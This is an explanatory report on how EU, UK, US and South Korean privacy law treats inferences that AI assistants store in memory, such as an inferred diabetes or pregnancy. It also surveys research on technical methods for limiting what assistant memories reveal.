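Purpose limitation means a company must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways. A company whose assistant saves "wants low-sugar recipes" to improve its menus cannot assume it may also use the entry to select advertisements. Article 6(4) lists factors for deciding whether a new use is compatible, including the link between the purposes, the setting in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. This test resembles contextual integrity, but it starts from the company's stated purpose rather than the norms of a social setting.

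Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires. The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, which could ask the organiser about that employee instead of downloading the whole list. In the recipe case, the preference is enough to plan a meal, and recording the disease as well adds health data for little benefit. A service that helps people manage diabetes would have more reason to record the disease. Because what counts as necessary depends on the purpose, a vague purpose such as "improving your experience" makes minimisation almost impossible to apply.

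In *Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-446/21, 2024), the Court held that a social network may not target advertising using all the personal data it has obtained, without any limit on time or distinction by type. Much the same objection could be made to an assistant that reprocesses years of conversations for every purpose.

Accuracy is the hardest principle to apply to inferences. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for their purpose. The profile entry "Asked for low-sugar recipes in May" is accurate whatever the reason for the request. "Has diabetes" would be false for about two-thirds of the people in the example. "Has a 31% chance of diabetes" could be correct as a statistic about the group and still lead an assistant to treat a healthy person as ill. An entry can also become false over time. For example, diabetes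 that starts in pregnancy usually disappears after the birth.

The safest way to comply is to store what the user asked for and the date, without recording a guess about why they asked. In the audit of real memory stores, GPT-4o classified most entries as direct statements or paraphrases, so this practice would mainly affect the minority that infer something the user didn't say.

### What the user can demand

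Articles 13 and 14 require the provider to tell people, among other things, why it uses their data, on what legal basis and for how long. Articles 15 to 21 give people rights they can exercise themselves. The provider normally has one month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. The rights apply differently to the three records in the example.

| Right | The user's messages | "Wants low-sugar recipes" | "Probably has diabetes" |
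|---|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the provider stored it |
| Correction (16) | Rarely useful, since they record what the user wrote | Yes, if wrong or out of date | Yes, if wrong |
| Erasure (17) | Yes, on the listed grounds | Yes, on the listed grounds | Yes, especially if the provider had no exemption under Article 9 |
| Portability (20) | Yes, if the basis is consent or contract | Probably, as it restates what the user provided | Usually no |
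| Objection (21) | If the basis is legitimate interests | If the basis is legitimate interests | If the basis is legitimate interests |

The right of access is the most useful way for users to find out what a provider has inferred about them. The EDPB's guidelines on access expressly include inferred data, such as the results of personalisation. A download that contains only conversations may therefore be incomplete if the provider also stores conclusions about the user. But the right covers only data that exist. If the assistant guesses from a conversation that a user has diabetes and uses the guess in one answer without storing it, the provider has processed health data but has no record of the guess to hand over.

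Users can have their data erased on specified grounds, for example if the provider no longer needs the data, the user has withdrawn consent, or the processing was unlawful from the start. Under Article 19, the provider must tell each recipient of the data about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the user disputes the diabetes entry, they can demand that the provider stop using the entry while checking its accuracy.

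The right of correction also has limits. Nowak could obtain his exam script, but the Court explained that he could not use the right to improve his answers afterwards. If a user writes "I'm diabetic" as a joke, the stored message is still an accurate record of what they wrote, but a profile entry that lists diabetes as a medical fact is wrong.

Objection may be more effective than deletion because it can cover the profiling itself. If a user deletes "probably has diabetes", the system may draw the same conclusion from next week's recipes. An objection to inferences about the user's health requires the provider to stop making them, unless it shows compelling grounds that override the user's interests. If the data is used for direct marketing, including profiling for it, the provider must stop even if it has such grounds. The right to object does not apply when the provider relies on consent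 or a contract, though the user can withdraw consent.

Complying with an objection takes some care, because the stored instruction can itself reveal sensitive information. "Make no inferences about health" would prevent the same inference as "never infer that this user has diabetes" but reveal much less.

The right to portability in Article 20 lets people move their data to another company, but only data they "provided". Under the authorities' guidelines, this includes data a company observes, such as an activity log, but not what it infers, such as a user category or a health assessment. One reason is that inferences are partly the company's own work. The user would therefore have a right to take their messages to a competitor, but not the diabetes inference, although the competitor's model could make the same inference from the messages. Companies can offer more than the law requires, as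 Anthropic does when it lets users export Claude's memory.

### When an answer becomes an automated decision

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, including those based on profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Most personalised answers have much smaller effects. If the assistant leaves sugar out of a recipe because it thinks the user has diabetes, the user may get a worse recipe but can ask for another. The AEPD gives a similar example, in which an agent selects events and writes summaries for employees based on interests they have declared.

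Article 22 would apply if a health insurer's assistant read the same conversations, inferred that the user had diabetes and refused to cover them without human involvement, because the refusal would affect the user's legal position and finances. The article would allow such a decision only if it were necessary for the contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Because the decision relies on health data, the insurer would generally need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, as well as suitable safeguards.

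The company that makes the inference can be responsible even if another company acts on it. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), a woman in Germany was refused a loan after a credit agency gave the lender a poor score for her. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender might not know how it was calculated. An assistant provider that sold a health-risk score to insurers would be in the agency's position if the insurers nearly always followed it.

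The decision could still fall under Article 22 even if an employee approved every refusal. The AEPD asks whether the person has the authority, training, information, independence and time to change the result.

Some cases between the recipe and the insurance refusal are hard to classify. For example, an assistant might stop suggesting night-shift jobs because it believes the user has diabetes. The user may never learn that the jobs existed, even though the assistant has not rejected an application. The AEPD, following earlier guidelines from the European authorities, looks for effects that significantly change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Leaving out job advertisements for months might meet this test, though leaving out a single one probably would not.

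If Article 22 applies, the person can also demand an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) began when an automated credit check led a mobile phone company to refuse someone a contract costing €10 a month. The Court held that the person must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the company running the check actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but the company could instead explain how different data would have changed the result. If it claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

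For the refused insurance customer, a useful explanation might be that requests for low-sugar recipes led to an inference of diabetes, and that the insurer would have offered cover without that inference. An insurer that used a language model could find this difficult to establish, because the explanation a model generates does not always match what produced its answer. Rerunning the decision without the recipe entries would provide better evidence than the model's explanation.

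### Impact assessments and guidance on memory

If processing is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 requires the company to assess the impact beforehand. The assessment must describe the processing, show why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the authority before processing begins.

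The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for large-scale processing of special-category data. In the audit of ChatGPT's memory, more than half of the people with saved entries had at least one that GPT-4o placed in this category. A provider with millions of European users would therefore struggle to argue that its memory system did not need an assessment. Whether smaller uses need one varies. The AEPD does not require a new assessment for every AI agent, but it advises companies to review their existing assessments when they add one.

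The AEPD's 71-page guidance, published in February 2026, is one of the most detailed treatments of agents' memory by a European authority. It is written for organisations and does not cover domestic use, so it does not settle how a consumer assistant should work. However, the same GDPR articles apply in both settings, and several of the recommendations would fit either.

The AEPD's guidance distinguishes the working memory that an agent uses for its tasks from the logs that record what it did. Each can contain a profile of the user. Memory designs range from a single store, where the agent chooses what to read, to separate stores for each purpose, case and user. The AEPD does not prescribe one design, but it warns that without separation, details from one customer's case could appear in another's. With memory divided by purpose, an agent booking travel could not read a diabetes entry from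 a meal-planning task, which is more reliable than expecting a model to ignore it.

The AEPD also recommends fixed retention periods, regular removal of outdated entries, and a switch that turns storage off, as distinct from a prompt telling the model to disregard what it has stored. For components that serve many tasks, such as an external language model, it suggests keeping almost no content in the logs, since a single supplier could otherwise collect prompts and inferences about the same people from many sources. In a summary for companies, the law-firm blog Inside Privacy adds that keeping data "just in case" can conflict with purpose limitation and minimisation.

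Logs are harder to limit than memory because they also protect people. Without them, nobody can find out which entries influenced a decision or whether someone misused the data. But the AEPD notes that overly detailed logs become a means of surveillance, particularly of employees. A log could record when the agent read a dietary entry but not what the entry contained.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, has similarly warned that memory that persists between tasks makes a system more likely to keep and use personal data in unexpected ways, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*.

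### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes are still a proposal in December 2026, so the existing text applies. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament can start once Parliament agrees on its own position. This may take some work, since noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had proposed on data protection and online privacy.

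The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation just because someone else could identify the person. The EDPB and EDPS opposed this, and the member states have kept the existing definition and added provisions on pseudonymised data. The change would have made little difference to an assistant provider, which knows whose account each chat comes from, but companies that receive only an advertising ID with a chat title could have benefited more.

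The Commission also proposed making it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made them. Council drafts from early 2026 dropped this change to Article 22, and White's account of the October position does not list it among the amendments.

The provisions on AI could matter more for memory. The Commission proposed exempting from Article 9 some special-category data that remain in AI systems despite efforts to remove them. The exemption covered operating a system as well as developing one. White reports that the member states would allow sensitive data to be used to train AI models, with new safeguards. In *AI* (2026), noyb criticises their position for creating "massive loopholes for AI". A provider might rely on the Commission's exemption for health details that its filters had missed, but the exemption would not obviously cover a system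 that sets out to infer that a user has diabetes and saves the result.

Another proposed change would let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. Writing for netzpolitik.org, Turki (2026) described research for the European Trade Union Institute that warned of weaker data rights for employees. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A user who suspected that an insurer had learned about a supposed illness from their chats might want the records for a lawsuit. Under the Commission's version, the provider could argue that this purpose justified a refusal.

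## Rules outside the GDPR

Suppose an adult who uses a free assistant asks it, in three separate chats, about alcohol-free wine, a remedy for nausea and the right dose of folic acid. She never mentions a pregnancy. The provider infers that she is probably pregnant, saves this in her profile and uses it to show her ads for prams. The advertisers receive only aggregate figures.

Under the GDPR, the provider would almost certainly need her explicit consent. Some other laws would let the provider show the ads until she objects.

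### Two other EU laws

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, applies alongside the GDPR. Its duties depend mainly on what a system does and where people use it, rather than on the data it holds. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain practices, including the use of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

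Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. An ad for a pram would clearly not meet this test, and under Recital 29 lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. The provider would be at more risk if its assistant inferred that the user feared a miscarriage and kept steering her towards an unsafe supplement.

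The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. They therefore apply to an assistant that infers anxiety from a user's tone of voice, but not to one that infers it from typed messages. Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but it does not require them to tell people what the AI has inferred.

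The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Suggesting recipes and choosing ads are not on the list. Under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it plays only a minor part in a decision. Profiling alone does not make an ordinary assistant high-risk, because the assistant is not a listed system. The same assistant would be high-risk if a recruiter used it to rank job applicants.

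Even then, most of the duties have not started. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The amendment kept the existing bans and added two more, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies much more directly to the pregnancy case. Article 26 bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special-category data, even if the user consents. An online platform is a service that stores users' content and distributes it to the public, which includes a social network but probably not a private chat with an assistant. The same pram ad could therefore be illegal in a social media feed but legal beside a chat if the user had given explicit consent.

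### California's treatment of inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. The state attorney general's *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) concluded that people could demand to see inferences that a company had generated itself.

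In their analysis, a business must disclose an inference when two conditions are met. The business must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information the CCPA lists, which include purchases, online activity and even public records. It must also use the inference to build a profile, meaning to predict something about the person. A shop that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel, then deletes it, does not meet the second condition. A provider that infers a pregnancy to choose ads meets both.

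The legislator suggested in the letter that a company does not "collect" an inference it has generated. Bonta and Lee replied that the right covers information collected about a consumer, even if it was not collected from the consumer. Companies had also worried about trade secrets. Under the opinion, a company may keep its algorithm secret but must normally disclose the inferences the algorithm produced about the person. A company that claims an inference is itself a trade secret must prove it. Courts give the opinion weight but are not bound by it.

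The distinction between "about" and "from" may make it harder for users to have an inference deleted. Bonta and Lee describe the right to delete as covering information that a business collects *from* people. On that reading, the user could see the entry "probably pregnant" but could not necessarily have it deleted.

She could have it corrected if it was wrong, under a right that California added later. Loomba and Leong (2026) argue in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that these rights suit assistant memory well, because saved entries are usually in an ordinary searchable database rather than in the model's weights. Correction matters particularly for pregnancy, which Bonta and Lee give as an example of an inference that can be painful when it is wrong or out of date. A user who has had a miscarriage might otherwise keep seeing ads for prams.

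California also gives extra protection to sensitive personal information, including health information. A user can tell a business to use it only as needed for services that an average consumer would reasonably expect, according to the statutory wording reproduced by Proteus Cyber. Future of Privacy Forum's *CPRA Law Tech Series* (2022) explains that information is exempt if a business handles it without the purpose of inferring characteristics. A stored question about folic acid might therefore be exempt if the assistant keeps it only to answer follow-up questions. The exemption would not cover an inference of pregnancy that the provider draws to sell ads.

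This is nearly the opposite of the EU court's approach, under which a company's purpose does not decide whether data is sensitive. The Californian right also requires the user to act, so the provider can show the ads until she does. California's better-known right to opt out of the sale or sharing of data would probably not help her, because the provider uses its own records and sends the advertisers nothing about her.

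### Automated decisions in California

California's new rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They will have to notify people beforehand, explain the logic and outcome on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

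These duties won't apply to the pram ads, because the definition of a significant decision expressly excludes advertising. It covers decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare services. The California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it narrowed its earlier draft to make the rules simpler for businesses. It removed insurance from the list of significant decisions, dropped provisions on profiling for behavioural advertising, and limited the rules to decisions made without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

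The provider would still have to assess the risks. Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025) lists processing sensitive information among the activities that require an assessment. Businesses must complete these assessments by the end of 2027 and send the CPPA a first summary by 1 April 2028, but the user would not receive a copy.

### Federal law and Washington State

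The United States has no general federal privacy law. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, applies to healthcare providers and insurers, so it does not normally cover what someone tells a consumer chatbot. The FTC can still act against deceptive and unfair practices in most industries.

The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2021 Flo Health, whose app tracks periods and pregnancies, settled FTC allegations that it had promised to keep users' health data private but passed some of it, including the fact that a user was pregnant, to companies such as Facebook and Google. An assistant provider that promised not to use health topics for ads, then used an inferred pregnancy to target them, could face a similar complaint.

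If the provider openly disclosed the practice, the FTC would probably have to show that it was unfair. Unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. An unwanted pram ad would rarely cause such an injury. The FTC's case would be stronger, but still uncertain, if ads on a shared computer revealed a pregnancy to an abusive partner.

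In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. According to a statement by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, the agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The inquiry can inform later cases or legislation, but it does not itself impose rules.

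State law can be much stricter. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most businesses since March 2024, covers health information that a company infers from other data, including with machine learning. The company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service the consumer requested. If a provider infers from a user's question about alcohol-free wine that she is pregnant, it would need her consent to use that inference to show her pram ads. The Act also lets individuals sue, which the CCPA allows only for certain data breaches.

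### State chatbot laws and minors

By June 2026, 11 US states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). The laws mostly concern safety, protections for minors, and telling users that they are talking to an AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes data-protection provisions in state bills, some of which would ban companies from selling chat logs or using people's messages for advertising.

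California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, has some of the most detailed rules on memory. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companion chatbots to keep memory off by default for anyone under 18. Only a parent can switch it on, so it stays off if no parent has linked an account.

The definition of memory has a substantial gap because it excludes information needed to "enable user preferences". A provider might argue that this exclusion lets it remember that a teenager wants recipes without pork, although the entry could reveal the teenager's religion. A chatbot can also keep old conversations for users aged 16 and 17 to continue, as long as the company does not use the conversations to build a lasting profile.

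The advertising rules are stricter. A company may not sell personal information from a child's chats or use it to target ads at the child. It can still choose ads based on the child's age, approximate location, device, and any interest in a product that the child expresses during the session, but it may not use these details to profile the child. If a 16-year-old asks which pregnancy test to buy, an ad for one could therefore be legal, but an ad based on the assistant's guess that she is pregnant would not be.

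The California State Assembly's *SB 1119* covers "companion chatbots", a term that depends partly on whether the system can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A general-purpose assistant with memory could meet that description, although the law has several exemptions. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over some violations that cause actual harm, including breaches of the memory rule.

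### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the provider would again need explicit consent if the inferred pregnancy counted as health data. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has taken a somewhat narrower view of inferences than the EU court. In its guidance, the ICO considers how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. The inference behind the pram ads would probably still count as health data, since the provider draws it on purpose and treats the user differently because of it.

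A British case concerned the user's right to object on very similar facts. In 2017, Facebook started showing Tanya O'Carroll ads about babies and motherhood when she had only just found out she was pregnant. She sued Meta for continuing to target her after she had objected. Meta argued that its ads were aimed at groups rather than individuals and so were not direct marketing. The ICO supported O'Carroll, and in March 2025 Meta settled by agreeing to stop using her data to target ads at her. Because the case never reached judgment, it does not bind other companies.

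The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's rules on automated decisions from February 2026. Companies can now make most significant decisions without human involvement if they tell people and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The stricter rules remain for decisions based on special-category data. An employer whose software rejected someone because it inferred they were pregnant would still need explicit consent or a specific legal ground, and would probably be breaking discrimination law as well. Using the same inference to show someone a pram ad would not normally count as a significant decision.

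In January 2026 the ICO published an analysis of AI agents, which it described as early thinking rather than formal guidance. It warned that companies might define an agent's purposes too broadly, that agents might infer special-category data unintentionally, and that personal assistants could gather a lot of information in one place. Spain's data-protection authority raises similar concerns but gives much more detail on how to design memory.

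### South Korea

South Korea's privacy regulator has acted both on chat data and on sensitive inferences used for advertising. In 2021 it fined the start-up Scatter Lab 103 million won (about $92,000) over Iruda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old student. The company had built Iruda using private KakaoTalk messages that people had uploaded to its relationship-advice apps. Its privacy policy mentioned "developing new services", but the regulator decided that users could not have expected this to include a chatbot.

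In 2024 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Meta 21.6 billion won (about $15 million), partly for using people's page likes and ad clicks to create advertising categories related to religion, sexual orientation and other sensitive subjects. Korean law requires separate consent for sensitive information, including health information. The regulator's reasoning would easily extend to a category for pregnant users inferred from their chats.

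### The same ads under each law

The table applies the rules to the adult user, except in the row on minors.

| Law | Saving "probably pregnant" | Showing pram ads because of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No specific restriction for typed chats | Legal unless the ads manipulate or exploit her in a way likely to cause significant harm |
| EU Digital Services Act | No specific restriction | Banned on online platforms, which probably do not include private chats |
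| California: CCPA | Legal, but the provider must disclose it on request, correct it if wrong and assess the risks | Legal until she limits the use of her sensitive data |
| California: SB 1119, for minors, from July 2027 | Memory off unless a parent enables it | Banned |
| US federal law | Legal if the provider has not misled her | Legal if the provider has not misled her and the practice is not unfair |
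| Washington State | Requires consent, since the recipes and advice do not depend on it | Requires consent |
| United Kingdom | Requires explicit consent | Requires explicit consent, and must stop if she objects |
| South Korea | Probably requires separate consent | Probably requires separate consent |

The advertising rules are easiest to apply when an ad is labelled and separate from the assistant's answer. A provider could instead let the inferred pregnancy influence which products the assistant recommends. S. 4199, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, warns in its findings that chatbots could mix ads into their responses, or that their training could lead them to steer users towards products. If a user asked for a holiday packing list and it included a particular brand of maternity swimwear, the user would struggle to tell whether anyone had paid for the suggestion.

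## Reducing exposure without losing useful adaptation

Most of these laws govern what a provider may do with a record it already has. Developers can also change the record or which parts of it a model reads before answering. Either change can remove information the assistant needs, so a method is worth using only if its privacy benefit outweighs the harm to the answers.

### The trade-off as a formula

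Let S be a trait that a user would rather keep private, such as religion, and let Z be the record that a particular party can read. The aim is to

maximise A(Z) subject to I(Z; S) ≤ c

A(Z) is adaptation accuracy when the assistant works from Z. I(Z; S), the mutual information between the record and the trait, measures how much reading the record reduces uncertainty about the trait, averaged over all users. It is zero if people of every religion have the same mix of records, and highest if the record always reveals the user's religion. The designer chooses the cap, c.

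Z depends on who is reading the data, so trimming a memory entry lowers I(Z; S) for the assistant but not for a provider that keeps the full log.

### Three ways to remember a diet

Suppose that 5% of users belong to a certain religion, that 90% of its members avoid pork and alcohol, and that 10% of all users do. These numbers are invented. If the system stores only "avoids pork and alcohol", the probability that this user is a member becomes

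(0.05 × 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.45

Suppose the system also keeps a message about dining after sunset this month, and members are 30 times as likely to send such a message as other people with the same diet. The probability of membership then rises from 45% to 96%, because the odds rise from about 0.82 (0.45/0.55) to about 24.5. The message doesn't improve recipe advice, because the assistant already has the user's dietary restrictions.

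A third option is to give every user the same entry, "ask about dietary needs".

| What the memory contains | Probability of membership | Recipe advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask about dietary needs", for every user | 5% | Suitable, but only after a question each time |
| "Avoids pork and alcohol" | 45% | Suitable without a question |
| The preference and the sunset message | 96% | Suitable without a question, and no better |

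Distilling the messages to the preference they support lowers the estimated probability that the user belongs to the religion from 96% to 45%, without making the recipes worse. Rewording the entry cannot lower it further, because the diet itself is evidence of the religion. A reader starts with about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about membership, and learning whether someone has the diet removes about 0.14 bits on average. Any record that always lets the assistant work out the diet must reveal at least that much. A record can reveal less only if the assistant asks the user about the diet or accepts some mistakes.

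Asking the user can also expose a preference, because a provider that keeps its chat logs will store a reply like "no pork, please".

The minimum exposure depends on the preference. It is close to zero for a preference for short answers and high for a diet that few people follow unless they belong to a particular group. Capping the average exposure can also leave some people unprotected. If the records proved group membership for one user in a thousand and revealed almost nothing about the rest, the mutual information between the records and membership would be only about 0.004 bits, but those few users would have no protection.

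### Why removing names fails

GPT-4 could still infer many attributes from Reddit comments after names and places were masked, and removing labels from memory has the same weakness. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in messages to other people. They gave assistants the memories of ten invented users, adding three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistants then answered routine requests about hotels, travel and meals. A second model, which could not see the memories, had three guesses at the trait.

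The researchers counted only tasks that an assistant could complete without using the trait. They also subtracted the correct guesses that the second model made when the memory contained nothing about the trait. When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the trait, but at least one of its five replies revealed it in 25.2% of cases. The rate was 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the clues were considerate requests, such as asking for no pork in the shared dishes or for a fridge to store medication.

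Deleting the trait's name from memory barely helped. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the second model's first guess was right in 21.0% of cases before the deletion and 20.6% after. One tax record, for example, still listed insulin and glucose monitors after the researchers had removed the diagnosis.

Some of this exposure is avoidable. Huang and colleagues suggest that an assistant can ask whether a room has a fridge without mentioning that it is for medication. Other requests require some disclosure, as when a guest who doesn't eat pork needs a suitable meal from the cook.

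Tools that remove identifiers also miss some obvious ones. *RAT-Bench* (2026) found that one tool, Scrubadub, left in some social security and credit card numbers, and that language models removed an identifier from one text but missed it in a similar one. In *Beyond PII*, an advanced tool, Rescriber, did not stop models from inferring attributes, though it was built only to hide identifiers. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) recommends judging such tools by whether an attacker can still identify the person, not just by which words they remove.

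### Sending only the relevant text

An assistant can also read less of the history. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, Hayashi and Shin (2026) split each history into sentences and used a small model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a request arrives, their software ranks the sentences by their similarity to the request and passes on the best matches, up to 8,000 characters, or about 5% of the average history.

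The method was tested on 180 multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.4% with either the filtered text or the whole history. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 40.6% with the filtered text and 43.3% with the whole history, a difference of five questions. Without any history, both models scored between 20% and 22%.

The filter found the relevant evidence for only 61% of the questions. When the researchers supplied only the relevant evidence, about 1% of the history, both models scored 15.6 points higher than with the full history. A better filter could therefore both improve the answers and reduce exposure, at least until it reaches the floor.

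The method did badly when a user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, because the filter can retrieve the message that states the preference and miss the later one that withdraws it. On these questions, accuracy was 16.7 points lower with the filter than with the full history, and 33.3 points lower with a model-written summary of the history. There were only 30 such questions, so the gaps amount to five and ten answers. Still, using something the user asked it to forget is one of the worst mistakes an assistant with memory can make. Hayashi and Shin conclude that the system must apply such requests to the stored history.

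The experiments measured accuracy and cost but not leakage, and the 5% of the text that is sent could still include most of the revealing parts. A request for dinner ideas, for example, would probably match a message about dining after sunset. The software also has to store the other 95% so that it can search it.

A stricter filter can remove helpful memories along with irrelevant ones. Hannoon and colleagues passed on only memories whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. The rate of failures involving irrelevant memories fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but the rate of failure to use helpful memories rose from 23.3% to 71.3%.

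### Separating memories by subject and by audience

The same researchers' other method, grouping memories under headings, interferes much less with the use of helpful memories. When the sorting model could add its own headings, such as family, intrusions fell by 8.8 points and failures to use helpful memories fell from 23.3% to 20.7%. With eleven fixed headings, intrusions fell by 5.7 points and the use of helpful memories got slightly worse.

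Headings only indicate what is relevant, since the model still reads everything. They work least well for memories that fit under more than one heading, such as a diet, which could go under food, health or religion. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) describes a system with a firmer separation. It stores exact private values apart from a sanitised version of the memory, and retrieves a value only when the task requires it and the user consents.

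Software can also enforce a limit based on who is present. *Authorization Before Context* proposes a rule for assistants that take part in conversations with several people. Each memory carries a list of the people who were there when the assistant recorded it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation and Aud(m) is the list attached to memory m, the software loads m only if

V ⊆ Aud(m)

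A user's assistant can use a recorded fact only if everyone now present was in the conversation where it was recorded. If it records a fact in a chat with the user and Bob, it can use that fact with them again, but not in a group that includes Ana. If the software can't tell who is present, it loads only public information.

In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the prompt. This result follows from the rule, so it mainly confirms that the software applied the rule correctly. The rule assumes that the chat service correctly identifies the participants. It also sometimes blocks too much. If Bob and Ana each learned about the user's new job in separate chats, the assistant can't mention it when both are present. If a summary combines information from chats with different audiences, the software withholds it from everyone except the user, because it cannot check each fact in the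 summary.

The rule does not help when the user is alone and drafting a letter, for example to a landlord. Only the user is present, so the rule lets the software use every memory, including those the landlord should not see. To cover this case, the software would have to count the letter's recipient as present.

### Rewriting what the user types

The methods described so far act on text the system has already stored. Attribution Shield, a tool by Dash and colleagues, works before a memory is saved. It predicts which memory ChatGPT would save from a message, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it might turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting.

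The researchers tested the rewriting method on about 36 messages from real users. GPT-4o rated 94.4% of the rewrites from a specially trained model, and all of those from a model given only examples, as revealing less about the user than the originals. Two of the researchers reached similar conclusions and found that the rewritten question was still useful in 87% of cases for the trained model and 91% for the model given examples.

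The paper describes this result as over 94% of rewrites preventing attribution, but the test only compared two versions to see which attributed less to the user. Someone who asks a general question about quitting cannabis is still more likely to use it than someone who doesn't ask. The usefulness test also covered only the immediate reply. If a rewrite succeeds, ChatGPT saves no personal fact, so it can't use that fact to adapt later replies.

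How much removing personal details harms an answer depends on the task. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time, and scored the new answers with a reward model. Removing details about relationships from a request to do a specific task lowered the score by 14.25 points. Removing financial details from a request for information raised it by 0.56. The points have no natural unit, but the contrast suggests that some personal details only make the answer worse.

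Replacing a detail with an invented one can be worse than removing it. In a specific task, removing health details scored 14 points higher than replacing them, because replacement led the model to give advice for the wrong illness. Replacing details worked slightly better when the user wanted empathy or an example calculation. Liu and colleagues also found that details often overlap. For instance, if a message says someone is a student, deleting a remark about studying hides very little.

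### Giving the recipient a different detail

An invented detail does less harm when the recipient doesn't need the true one. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who wants time off for a job interview. The assistant could leave out the reason, give a vague one, or invent a plausible one, such as a training session.

They compared these strategies in 792 scenarios written by a language model, with seven models as the assistant. A simulated recipient asked two follow-up questions, and another model then tried to guess the private details. An exact guess counted as 1 and a guess in the right category as 0.5. The table gives averages over the seven models. The combined score multiplies the usefulness of the replies by the share of private information that stayed hidden.

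| Strategy | Leakage | Usefulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Leave the detail out | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Give a vague version | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Substitute another detail | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Substitution had the best combined score because the replies remained useful, although leaving the detail out leaked less with every model. Follow-up questions weakened vague replies the most, raising exact guesses by 11.8 points, compared with 3.9 for substitution. Xiao and colleagues explain that vague replies sound evasive and invite more questions.

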